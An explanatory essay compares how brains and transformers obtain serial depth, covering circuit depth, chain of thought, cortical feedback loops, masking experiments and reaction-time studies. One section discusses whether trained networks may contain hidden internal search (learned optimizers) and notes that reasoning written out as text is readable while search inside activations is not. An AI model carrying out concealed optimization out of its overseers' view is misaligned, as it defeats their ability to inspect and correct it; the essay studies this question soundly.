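# Serial Depth, Recurrence and Chain of Thought in Brains and Transformers

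## What is serial depth, and why compare brains and transformers on it?

Serial depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of a computation where each step needs the result of the one before. Width is how much a system computes at the same time. Multiplying a thousand separate pairs of numbers at once takes a lot of width but almost no depth, because no product depends on another. Playing out a game of chess takes depth, because each reply depends on the move before it.

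Human brains and transformers, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their depth in different ways. Neurons in the brain's cortex connect in loops, so activity can go round them for as long as a problem takes. A transformer has a fixed stack of layers and runs through it once for each word or part of a word it produces. If a problem needs more steps than the stack allows, the model has to output intermediate text and take it back in as input. The difference matters to neuroscientists, who would like to know what the loops are for, and to AI researchers, who often reason from human thinking to what a trained network may be doing inside. That inference depends on how alike the two systems are, and depth is one of the respects in which their likeness is most in doubt.

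### Five cups and eight swaps

Five cups stand in a row in places numbered 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup in place 1. Someone swaps the cups in these pairs of places, in order: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 1 and 4, 3 and 5. Where does the ball end up?

Most people would follow the ball. It moves to place 2, stays there through the second swap, moves to 3, stays, moves back to 1, stays, moves to 4 and stays. None of these eight steps can start early. For example, whether the fifth swap moves the ball depends on where the first four left it.

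Four people working together can finish sooner. Each takes two consecutive swaps and writes a table showing where a cup starting in each of the five places ends up. In the second round they merge the four tables into two. The table for the first four swaps sends place 1 to place 3, and the table for the last four sends place 3 to place 4. In the third round they merge those two tables and find the ball at place 4, as before. A thousand swaps would take a thousand steps one at a time but only ten rounds of merging, since each round halves the number of tables.

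Merging works because the swaps can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same, a property called associativity. Merging reduces depth but increases width, because the person holding the fifth and sixth swaps doesn't know where the ball will be by then and has to work out the answer for every place it might be.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used this kind of puzzle to study state tracking, or keeping an up-to-date record of something that changes with each new input. They call the one-at-a-time method sequential and the merging method associative. The puzzle is a reasonable choice because, with five or more objects, many other tracking problems, such as evaluating a logical expression, can be translated into it.

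Some problems need a much larger table to merge their steps. Suppose the list also contained conditional instructions, such as "if cup A is at the left end, swap 2 with 3, otherwise swap 4 with 5". Five rows would no longer be enough, because the table would need a row for each of the 120 possible arrangements of the cups. For a deck of 52 cards with similar rules, the number of rows has 68 digits. A fair measure of how serial a problem is therefore has to limit the width that can be used to avoid the steps.

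Computer scientists can measure serial depth as circuit depth, the smallest number of successive gates (elementary operations) with which a circuit of reasonable size can compute a function. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) apply this measure to neural networks in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They don't simply count layers because a layer has no clear definition. For example, it is unclear whether a normalization operation counts as a layer, or whether an attention layer should count as deeper than a plain linear one. Circuit depth is a property of the function itself, so it doesn't depend on how an engineer divides the network into layers. Without the limit on circuit size, a giant lookup table could replace any computation.

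### One pass through a transformer

A language model first splits its input text into tokens, each a word or part of one. It turns every token into a long list of numbers and adds information about the token's position. These lists then pass through the layers in order. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes each layer as two operations. The first, attention, gives every token a weighted sum of information from itself and the tokens before it, with larger weights on the tokens that match best by a learned measure. The second transforms each token's list separately. The layer adds both results to the existing lists and passes them on. Each layer processes all tokens at the same time, which makes a transformer very wide.

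At the top of the stack, the last token's list determines the next token. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The model appends the new token to the text and runs the whole stack again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

Why can activity never return to an earlier layer within a pass? Write h(i, ℓ) for the list of numbers at token i after layer ℓ. Then

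h(i, ℓ) depends only on h(1, ℓ−1), h(2, ℓ−1), …, h(i, ℓ−1).

In a transformer's forward pass, each layer's computation at a token depends on the previous layer's outputs at that token and earlier ones. A chain of dependent layers in a 40-layer network therefore has at most 40 steps, whether the input has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. A longer input adds parallel computation but no more layers.

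If each swap of the cups were one token and the network followed one swap per layer, the arrangement after the first swap would be at layer 1, the arrangement after the second at layer 2, and the final arrangement, after eight swaps, at layer 8. A 40-layer network would not have enough layers to follow 41 swaps this way. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) make this limit central to their case against the transformer design in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, arguing that each updated state has to lie deeper than the last until the layers run out. A network that merged the eight swaps in pairs, and then merged the results in pairs, could have the final arrangement by layer 3.

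Besides running out of layers, a transformer can compute a result too late for its lower layers to use. Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes treated the bank as a riverbank in one answer, then said a cash machine there was highly likely when asked about one. According to Mozer and colleagues, the network had resolved "bank" to "riverbank" only in its deeper layers, so the lower layers were still working with the ambiguous word when they processed the next question. They add that newer models make this mistake much less often.

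The number of layers also doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, point out that a standard transformer uses the same stack of layers for "what's 2+2" as for a 30-by-30 maze, whereas people put less effort into tying their shoes than into writing a proof.

A language model can get round the limit by writing a chain of thought (CoT), a series of intermediate steps that it writes as tokens and then reads back before it answers. For the cups, the model could write out the arrangement after every swap. Each new line would then need only the previous line and one more swap, which takes little serial depth, and the depth would add up across the passes. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues emphasise, writing tokens and reading them back is the only way in a standard transformer for something computed in a late layer to reach an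 early one.

### Loops, and how to unroll them

A system is recurrent if it feeds its internal state back into itself and so reuses the same machinery. Its state at each moment is a function of its previous state and the new input, s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t)). A person following the ball does this with one finger, applying the same rule for moving it eight times.

van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, distinguish two sorts of connection that make a network recurrent. Lateral connections feed an area's output back into the same area, and feedback connections carry it to a lower one. A network with neither is feedforward, and the number of transformations between its input and its output never changes.

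The two designs are less distinct than they sound, because anyone can unroll a recurrent network that runs for a finite time into a longer network without loops, with one copy of the machinery for each time step. The finger that moves eight times becomes eight fingers in a row, each moving once and passing the position on. So a loop gives a system no extra power over a stack that is deep enough. But a thousand swaps need a thousand copies in the stack, while the looped version needs the same single finger and more time. The loop can also stop early when the list is short. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte stress that an unrolled network may be far too deep to fit in a skull or on a chip, and that a deep network can be folded back into a loop only where its layers can all do the same job.

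*A direct interareal feedback-to-feedforward circuit in primate visual cortex* reports that such loops, in which pairs of cortical areas are connected in both directions, occur throughout the neocortex of all mammalian species, but that their role is poorly understood. The wiring alone doesn't show how much of thinking depends on them.

### Search, and the argument from recurrence

Search here means generating candidate plans or answers, evaluating them against a goal and choosing among them. The standard reference, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in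 the bottle very reliably without doing any search, because a person did the search when designing it.

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), a post by johnswentworth on the forum LessWrong, describes general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a broad class and returns a plan. Its evidence comes from people, such as an acquaintance who, within a couple of years, found emergency housing for 13 people, moderated online debates and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas, mostly without having done anything similar before. People seldom do this by listing whole plans and rejecting the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a gap in the calendar, because time is the tight constraint, and then picks the store.

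The definition is imprecise at its boundaries. *Searching for Search*, another forum post, argues that beyond the clear-cut examples it is hard to say what "search" covers at all. This will matter to anyone looking for search inside a network.

Why would training produce such a thing? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Training has a budget P of optimization, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of options still in play. The world contains N situations, each needing its own behaviour. Training can spend f(x) of its budget on building a network that does x bits of search for itself when it runs, and spread the rest over the situations. Each situation then receives

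(P − f(x))/N + x.

As the world gets more varied, N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, and the network's own search provides nearly all of the optimization. They illustrate this with evolution, which could hardly encode a separate rule for every situation and instead produced brains that work out what to do on the spot. They admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications and describe the comparison with evolution as an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny.

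The trouble is that evolution was building looped brains, and today's training mostly works on transformers. The objection goes like this:

1. Human general-purpose search runs on recurrence.
2. A transformer's forward pass has no recurrence.
3. So human minds are only weak evidence that trained networks contain general-purpose search.

In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov agreed that search's ability to call itself on smaller problems should push training towards it, but only in recurrent architectures, "so notably not currently-popular transformer architectures". The post still made Vendrov think search inside networks was more likely than before. The 2019 paper also rates recurrent networks as likelier to develop internal search, since they can store intermediate results and keep working on them. It suggests that pressure to finish quickly favours ready-made rules of thumb,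 and conjectures that the shallowest possible circuit for a problem can never perform search.

The argument has a gap. Under premises 1 and 2, humans use loops and a forward pass has none, but the conclusion follows only if search needs loops, or at least more serial steps than a stack of layers provides. A human following the ball under the cups takes eight steps, but that doesn't mean every system has to. If planning steps can be merged the way swaps can, human loops may reflect resource limits on building a brain and be little evidence of what search requires. If they can't, the objection is a strong one against search within a single pass. Theorists do expect that some forms of planning can't be merged with any practical amount of width.

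The usual reply is that premise 2 is about the wrong system. In practice, people use a model that writes, reads what it has written and writes more, rather than a bare forward pass. This larger system can continue for as long as the problem takes, so the human case looks much closer to it than to a single pass. This is a good reply, but it changes what the human case is evidence for. A reader can at least partly follow a search that runs through written steps, whereas people who worry about learned search mostly mean search hidden in the activations. Mozer and colleagues aren't satisfied with written reasoning even as an account of thinking. They call it a "cop out" for the small inferences that people make automatically, such as choosing the right sense of "bank", because these shouldn't need spelling out.

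### Hofstadter's surprise

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, is probably the best-known person to have encountered this dispute in public. The Pulitzer Prize-winning *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and its successor, *I Am a Strange Loop*, trace the self to a kind of loop in which a system comes to represent itself. Such a loop is a matter of meaning rather than wiring, but someone who had spent decades on it was unlikely to expect much from a network that passes information in only one direction. Hofstadter was also a vigorous critic of the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

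In Amy Jo Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), Hofstadter was completely surprised that large language models are "all feed forward", with neurons firing in only one direction, and would never have expected deep thinking to come out of such a network. It made no sense, Hofstadter said, "but that just shows that I'm naive". Hofstadter concluded that perhaps the human mind is less mysterious and complex than it had seemed while writing *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

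Hofstadter's change of mind had limits. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning against treating systems that know the world only through text as reliable authorities on it. But in Horgan's *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (2025), Hofstadter was still frightened, by then of AI as a whole.

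One person's surprise, even Hofstadter's, is weak evidence about how networks work, but it raises a question that the numbered argument leaves open. If a network without internal loops behaves capably, either deep thinking needs no loop or the system has a loop through its own text. In the interview, Hofstadter gave the first explanation and never mentioned the second.

Readers of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, the forum post that brought the interview to a wider audience, noticed the omission at once. One compared the model's loop to jotting down thoughts and rereading them. Another compared being a language model to having amnesia in which each new word wipes out every thought and leaves only a record of what one has said. This overstates the loss, because when a transformer produces its next token, attention still draws on the activity computed at all the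 earlier tokens, layer by layer. But activity from a given layer can feed only the layers above it, so the first layer gets nothing from earlier passes except the text.

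## What do the brain's feedback loops add to one pass through cortex?

The number of layers in a transformer limits how many steps in series it can take in one pass. In a brain, time sets the limit. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so a judgement made in half a second has room for only about a hundred steps in series. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard reasoned this way in 1982, and Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, called the result the hundred-step rule. Their examples were naming a picture and deciding whether a sound is an English noun. The best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general.

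The rule limits only depth, since billions of neurons can work side by side during each step. But a brain's width is limited too. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, considered a network with one unit for every possible line between two points on the retina. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, so there would be several times more pairs of fibres than the brain's estimated hundred billion neurons. Feldman and colleagues also estimated that messages between neurons carry a few bits at most. The merging method that solved the cup puzzle in three rounds would therefore work in a brain only while the tables stayed small.

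Philosophers at the University of Hong Kong object that what counts as a step depends on how the process is described, since pressing a print button is one step for the user and many for the computer. They also object that the argument seems to assume that a conventional program must do one thing at a time. Neither objection affects the limit if a step means one neuron's response and we count only the longest chain of dependent steps.

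Connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units, originally used the rule against theories that treat thinking as a program operating on symbols. Defending those theories, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied, in a passage quoted by Chater and Oaksford, that the rule excludes only an "absurd" hypothesis about how brains implement such programs. They may be right, but a half-second judgement still has time for about a hundred neural steps, whatever program the brain runs.

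### An animal in 150 milliseconds

People can recognise what is in a picture in much less than half a second. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked people to respond only if they saw an animal. Participants were right 94% of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds. Much of that time goes on preparing and making the movement, so the researchers also recorded electrical activity at the scalp to time the visual part alone. About 150 milliseconds after the flash, the signal over the front of the head began to differ between pictures with and without an animal.

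Practice doesn't shorten this processing time. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, trained people for three weeks on a subset of the photographs and found that they categorized new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones. They concluded that the visual system cannot compress the stages it uses to process new pictures.

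At five milliseconds per step, 150 milliseconds allows about 30 steps. In that time the signal has to travel from the retina through the ventral stream, a series of cortical areas that models usually reduce to four: V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects. Because the time is so short, many neuroscientists have treated quick recognition as a single feedforward sweep.

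The timing doesn't rule out feedback loops, though. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* (Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly, 2014) reviews recordings in which an area sent signals back to the area just below it within about 10 milliseconds of the first responses. Neurons in IT cortex start responding 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appears, about 50 milliseconds before categorization is complete. That is long enough for a few short exchanges between neighbouring areas.

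### Pictures that need more time

If loops help with recognition, networks without them should fail on particular pictures. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) compared primates with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are feedforward image classifiers. They found hundreds of "challenge" images on which the primates did better. They also assembled control images that the primates recognized just as well as the challenge images.

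They then recorded from many neurons in the monkeys' IT cortex and measured when the activity contained enough information to identify the object. This happened about 30 milliseconds later for challenge images than for controls. The primates were equally accurate on both sets, so the delay can't simply mean that the challenge images were harder for them. The CNNs' top layers predicted about 50% of the variance in the earliest IT responses, but less than 20% at 150 to 200 milliseconds, when the objects in many of the challenge images became identifiable. A feedforward network therefore looks much more like the first wave of IT activity than like the later activity.

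A 30-millisecond delay could come from a loop or from a slower one-way route. Kar and DiCarlo tested this more directly in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Needed by the Primate Ventral Stream* by silencing a region near the front of the monkey brain. Activity in IT cortex and the monkeys' behaviour both became more like those of feedforward models. Since silencing this distant region changed activity in IT cortex, its signals must normally reach IT. Wehrheim and Kar's 2026 conference poster, *Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout of the Ventral Stream*, took the same view of the region's role.

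Covering part of an object also slows recognition. Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, showed 15 people objects that were fully visible, 60% covered or 80% covered, each for 34 milliseconds. They recorded the brain's magnetic field with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks activity millisecond by millisecond, and trained a classifier to decode from the recording which of two objects the person had seen. For fully visible objects, decoding first worked at 79 milliseconds and peaked at 139. For objects 60% covered, it first worked at 123 milliseconds and peaked at 199. When objects were 80% covered, decoding failed, although people still named the objects' categories better than chance.

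Rajaei and colleagues found that the patterns for partly covered objects were shifted in time, not just weaker. They trained a classifier on whole objects and tested it on covered ones, then did the reverse. A weaker signal could also make the classifier detect covered objects later, but if only the signal's strength differed, training on the stronger signal should have worked better.

One hypothesis is that the first sweep gives the brain a partial answer, and the brain uses the extra 60 milliseconds to complete it from what it has learned about objects. Wyatte and colleagues illustrate this with a bicycle that is hidden except for its wheels. Some of the IT neurons that respond to bicycles become active and send signals down to earlier areas, where they excite neurons for features that usually accompany wheels, such as a frame and handlebars. Those neurons then excite IT cortex, until its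 response is close to the one it would give to a whole bicycle.

### What a mask does

Much of the human evidence comes from backward masking, in which experimenters show a picture briefly and then replace it with a patterned image, the mask. The usual explanation, as Wyatte and colleagues describe it, is that the mask arrives too late to disturb the picture's first pass up through the visual areas but disrupts the feedback that follows. On this account, neurons in the lower areas are already responding to the mask when signals return from higher areas, so the feedback no longer matches the activity it meets and the person sees the picture poorly or not at all.

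As this account predicts, Rajaei and colleagues found that a mask made people worse at categorizing covered objects and made those objects harder to decode from MEG. The mask had no significant effect on whole objects.

Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, did find that the loops affect how the brain represents objects in plain view. They showed people 24 photographs of everyday objects, each followed by a mask after either 17 or 600 milliseconds. The early mask should interrupt the loops, while the late one leaves them more than half a second to run. The rest of the trial was the same. They recorded electrical activity in 31 people with electroencephalography (EEG), which shows when something happens, and blood flow in 27 with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where. In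 the EEG sessions, people answered a two-choice question about the picture correctly about 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one.

Decoding was similar in the two conditions until 110 milliseconds, when it became better with the late mask. The difference was largest at 230 milliseconds. It was modest, so Xie and colleagues ran a more demanding test, training the classifier on one condition and testing it on the other. From 120 milliseconds onward, accuracy was well below that of a classifier trained and tested on the same condition. The loops had therefore changed both the pattern and the strength of the activity representing each object. In the fMRI data, a classifier trained on one condition failed completely on the other in early visual cortex (V1 to V3) and barely worked in the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects.

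They compared brain activity with the eight layers of AlexNet, an early CNN, to see what kind of change this was. When the loops could run, activity in the lateral occipital complex shifted from resembling the network's middle layers towards resembling its later ones, as one would expect if the loops add depth.

The two studies may not really conflict over whole objects. The effect in the larger study was modest, and the smaller one, with 15 people, could easily have missed it. The studies also used different timings for their pictures and masks.

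### What masking cannot show

Masking experiments assume that the mask leaves the first sweep intact. But researchers originally explained masking without feedback, as Wyatte and colleagues note, and there is evidence that masks impair the first sweep. Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, showed 17 people streams of 11 pictures, at 17 or 34 milliseconds per picture, and asked whether the stream included a face. The target was always the sixth picture, so the others served as masks. They compared these streams with a slow condition in which each target appeared alone for half a second.

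| Time per picture | Individual pictures decoded best at | Face or object decoded best at |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 121 ms | 136 ms |
| 34 ms | 100 ms | 169 ms |
| 17 ms | 96 ms | 197 ms |

The information that separates faces from objects arrived later as the stream got faster. In a purely feedforward system it should have arrived at about the same time at every speed, so Mohsenzadeh and colleagues attribute the delay to extra processing by feedback loops. But the signal for individual pictures peaked earlier in the faster streams, because later pictures had cut the first sweep short. Decoding also started later in the fast streams, at 64 and 70 milliseconds, compared with 28 in the slow one. The team takes this later start as a sign that loops within areas already influence the earliest signals. If so, no mask can separate a pure feedforward pass from the recurrence that follows it.

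Masking also can't show which loop matters or how many times activity goes around it. Xie and colleagues count connections within an area, feedback from a neighbouring area and feedback from distant regions all as recurrence, and a mask could disturb any of them.

Other methods avoid some of these problems. Magnetic pulses to the scalp can briefly disrupt a chosen area, and in one experiment that Wyatte and colleagues review, pulses to V1 and V2 between 90 and 210 milliseconds after a picture appeared made people worse at spotting animals. IT cortex has normally begun to respond by then, so the pulses may have interrupted feedback, though the reviewers concede that they may also have interrupted slow feedforward signals from the fainter parts of the picture. Cooling provides cleaner evidence. When researchers temporarily cooled V5, a motion area in monkeys that sends feedback to V1, V2 and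 V3, those areas responded much more weakly to moving bars, especially faint ones, even though they still received their usual input from the eye. Feedback loops clearly affect recognition, and they matter most when the input is poor.

### The case for recurrence

van Bergen and Kriegeskorte accept that recurrence in the primate brain is beyond doubt and ask why the brain would use it. Perhaps loops only adjust the volume, so to speak, by directing attention or scaling activity, while a feedforward network does the real work. They argue instead that a recurrent algorithm is fundamentally better at visual inference, for several reasons.

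Feedback loops let a network vary its depth. Spoerer and colleagues built an image classifier that feeds its activity back into itself until the uncertainty in its answer falls below a set threshold, which takes more rounds for harder pictures. By moving the threshold, the researchers could make this one network match the accuracy of three feedforward networks of different sizes, using roughly as much computation as each. The loops did not improve accuracy for the same amount of computation, but they saved hardware because one network could replace three. An animal would benefit from the same flexibility, since it must sometimes respond at once and sometimes has time to look longer.

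Extra neurons and connections take up space and use energy in a brain, and the animal must either learn the strength of each connection from limited experience or inherit it through a genome of limited size. Reusing the same connections reduces all of these demands. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte add that having fewer parameters might also help a system generalize from few examples, though they note that very large feedforward networks often generalize surprisingly well.

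The third advantage is iterative inference, in which a system starts with a rough interpretation and improves it by applying the same operation repeatedly. The Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see in either of two orientations, is a simple example. Feldman and colleagues modelled it with 26 units and 138 links. Units that belong to the same reading of the drawing excite each other, and rival units inhibit each other. Each unit keeps updating its activity based on that of its neighbours until the network settles into one consistent reading.

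They treat ambiguous words in the same way. In "Bob threw a ball for charity", the word "ball" at first activates the sense of a sphere most strongly, because that sense is more common. The words "for charity" then strengthen the sense of a dance, and the network settles on that reading. The units for "ball" can still change when the later words arrive. A transformer has no route back to its lower layers, a problem that Mozer and colleagues illustrated with the fisherman's bank.

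### The unrolled reply

For quick recognition, there is a strong argument that a deep enough stack of layers can do whatever a loop does. By the hundred-step rule, half a second of looping unrolls into about a hundred sequential neural steps, and engineers build very deep networks, although a neural step and a layer are different units of work. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte themselves cite Liao and Poggio's proof that a residual network, a common type of deep feedforward network, is equivalent to a recurrent one if some of its layers have identical weights. Residual networks trained under this constraint performed similarly to unconstrained ones. So a loop and a deep stack can do about equally well on these tasks, but the loop needs far fewer parameters.

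This equivalence complicates studies that compare models. Rajaei and colleagues found that AlexNet matched people on whole objects but did much worse than people on covered ones, while a residual network with local loops matched people on both. But adding loops also adds depth, so the comparison can't show whether the looped network did better because it had loops or because it took more steps.

Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, tried to separate the two. They tested 15 networks on pictures of eight kinds of object, such as cats, buses and bananas. Some networks had loops within layers, some had loops from higher layers to lower ones, and some had both. For comparison, they built feedforward networks with extra layers and about as many parameters as the recurrent ones. They made the pictures harder to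 recognize in 16 ways, such as adding clutter, deleting parts or placing blobs on top, because earlier research had linked all of these changes to recurrent processing. After exclusions, they had data from 218 people who saw each picture for 50 milliseconds.

Model size predicted performance best, and recurrence made no apparent difference even on the harder pictures. The changes that made recognition difficult for larger models were also more like those that made it difficult for people, whatever the models' architecture. Maniquet and colleagues then compared which objects the models and people mistook for which. Among the recurrent models, but not the feedforward ones, larger models made mistakes less like people's.

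Other evidence favours recurrence. In 2019, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues reported in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* that a shallow recurrent network, CORnet-S, had the top score on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how closely models match the brain and behaviour. Its simulated IT responses also changed over time much as those of real monkeys do. Across the variants they tested, recurrence was the main factor that predicted both this score and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Maniquet and colleagues, who included CORnet-S among their models, agree that recurrent networks match brain activity and human reaction times better than feedforward networks of the same size, but have doubts about how well they match the errors people make.

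These findings fit together if recurrence is mainly a way of getting depth out of a small network. A looped network should then resemble the brain's activity over time, because both spread their computation over time, while the answers should depend on the system's total computation. Maniquet and colleagues caution that their conclusion applies to recurrence "in its present implementation". The kinds of loop they tested behaved much alike, whereas neuroscientists have linked different loops in the brain to different jobs, so the brain's loops may well do things these models leave out. Still, the evidence from quick recognition gives little reason to think that loops compute anything a deep enough stack of layers could not.

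### Layers and moments in language areas

*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) compared the brain directly with a transformer. Nine epilepsy patients, who had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers gave the same story to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers, and recorded the list of numbers each layer produced for each word.

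For every layer they then fitted a linear model that predicted the signal at an electrode from that layer's numbers. They repeated this in steps of 25 milliseconds, from two seconds before the start of the word to two seconds after it, to find when each layer predicted the signal best. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, early layers predicted best near the start of the word and later layers progressively later. The correlation between a layer's position and the time of its best prediction was 0.85 there. It was 0.92 in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 in the temporal pole, where the best predictions of the first and last layers were more than 500 milliseconds apart. The middle superior temporal gyrus, close to the auditory cortex, showed no clear order.

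These figures are for words GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, but the order also held for words it failed to predict and for another model, Llama 2. Goldstein and colleagues also considered whether the order could arise without any shared computation. Early layers might mostly represent the previous word, late layers the current one and middle layers a blend, which would be enough to produce an order in time. To test this, they generated 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in different proportions, and the real layers matched the order in the brain significantly better. Hand-built features for sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning didn't reproduce the order, though other versions of those features might.

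In April 2026, *Author Correction* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2026) replaced the coloured plots of the four language areas, which had appeared incorrectly in the online version. The correction changed only how the plots looked, not the results or conclusions.

The match is looser than the correlations suggest, because they describe only the order of the peaks, and several groups of layers peaked at the same moment. The signal was also averaged over a 200-millisecond moving window, which is long compared with the gaps between the peaks of neighbouring layers. A linear model can pick up information that the brain and the network share even if they compute it differently. So the result supports a similar order of processing, which is a much weaker claim than a similar algorithm.

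The result still bears on the question of loops because the sequence appears within single areas. A transformer uses a separate layer, with its own weights, for each stage, whereas a single patch of cortex seems to go through a comparable sequence, as a recurrent loop would. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks may be a better model of a language area than a transformer's stack of layers. They allow that the sequence could instead come from connections between distant areas, and they can't tell the two apart from their recordings.

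## Does deliberate human thought run one step at a time?

Recognising an animal or a word takes the brain well under a second. Deliberate thinking, such as comparing two unfamiliar shapes or choosing a move in a game, takes much longer. At five milliseconds per neural step, even three seconds is enough for about 600 steps in series. To find out how people use that time, psychologists usually make a task longer by a known amount and measure how much longer people take to answer.

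### Three straight lines

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings, each drawing showing ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same object from different angles, and the other half showed an object and its mirror image, so nobody could get the answer by spotting a feature that only one of them had. People took about 1 second to recognise a matching pair when both objects faced the same way, and 4 to 6 seconds, depending on the person, when the objects were 180 degrees apart. Between those angles, the time rose in a straight line, by about one second for every 60 degrees. Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning the drawing in the plane of the page. All eight people said they had imagined one object rotating until it lined up with the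 other.

Other mental steps are much quicker. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, had students memorise between one and six digits, then showed them a test digit and timed how long they took to decide whether it was on the list. Each extra digit added about 38 milliseconds to a base of about 400. Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the memorised ones in turn, at 25 to 30 comparisons a second. People can say digits to themselves at only about a quarter of that speed, so the students can't have been reciting the list.

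People seemed to keep checking after they had found a match. If they stopped at the match, they would check (s + 1)/2 of s digits on average before answering "yes", but all s before answering "no", so the line for "yes" answers would rise half as steeply. Sternberg found nearly equal slopes. One explanation is that looking at the result of each comparison takes so long that it is quicker to run through the whole list and look once.

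A third line of evidence comes from following a curve by eye. In 1986, Pierre Jolicoeur and colleagues showed people tangled curves with two marks on them and asked whether both marks lay on the same curve. People took longer when the marks were further apart along the curve, even though the straight-line distance between them stayed the same. They traced at an average of about 40 degrees of visual angle per second.

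Pieter Roelfsema, Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse found what may be the neural counterpart of this tracing in 1998. They trained monkeys to follow one of two curves from the point they were looking at to its far end, and recorded from neurons in the visual area V1. Neurons responding to the curve the monkey was following fired more strongly than those responding to the other, but only well after their first response to the picture. Later recordings from Roelfsema's laboratory showed that this extra activity began later in neurons responding to parts further along the curve. The picture on the retina had not changed, so the extra activity must have come from other neurons in the cortex, through the lateral and feedback connections that the brain also uses for difficult pictures.

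### A parallel process can produce the same line

Sternberg realised that a rising line doesn't prove that the comparisons take turns. Suppose they all start together and the person answers when the slowest one finishes. The more comparisons there are, the slower the slowest is likely to be, so the average time rises. If the comparisons don't affect each other, and each takes a time μ on average with a standard deviation of σ, the average time for the slowest of s comparisons is at most

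μ + σ(s − 1)/√(2s − 1).

This limit rises less steeply as the list gets longer. Sternberg's response times rose by more than the limit allows, which rules out a parallel process of this kind.

A linear rise in response time with list length doesn't rule out a parallel process whose comparisons share limited processing power. Suppose a list has four digits and each comparison needs 38 milliseconds of the system's full power. Done in turn, the comparisons finish after 38, 76, 114 and 152 milliseconds. If they all start at once, each gets a quarter of the power and takes four times as long, so they all finish at 152 milliseconds. With five digits, both methods take 190 milliseconds. Both add 38 milliseconds per digit, so an experimenter who sees only the final response can't tell them apart by the slope. In some versions, where comparison times vary randomly and each finished comparison frees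 its share of power for the rest, even the spread of response times is identical.

Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, argued that experimenters can and should distinguish the two despite their resemblance. In *A Note on Drawing Conclusions in the Study of Visual Search*, Townsend added that the slope of response time against the number of items mainly measures how well a system copes with extra load. A safer inference is that if the slope is zero, the system can't be taking the items one at a time.

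This ambiguity has long troubled research on visual search, where people look for a target among other items. *Distinguishing between parallel and serial processing in visual attention from neurobiological data* explains that researchers in the field adopted Sternberg's method and measured many slopes. In *Parallel and Serial Processes in Visual Search*, Thornton and Gilden judged the results largely inconclusive because the usual methods could not distinguish parallel from serial search, and they developed a stricter procedure.

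Even if people do check digits one at a time, the task doesn't require it, because no comparison needs the result of another. A transformer with enough width could make them all at once. Sternberg's line would then be evidence of a limit on width in the brain, but little evidence about the serial depth of the problem.

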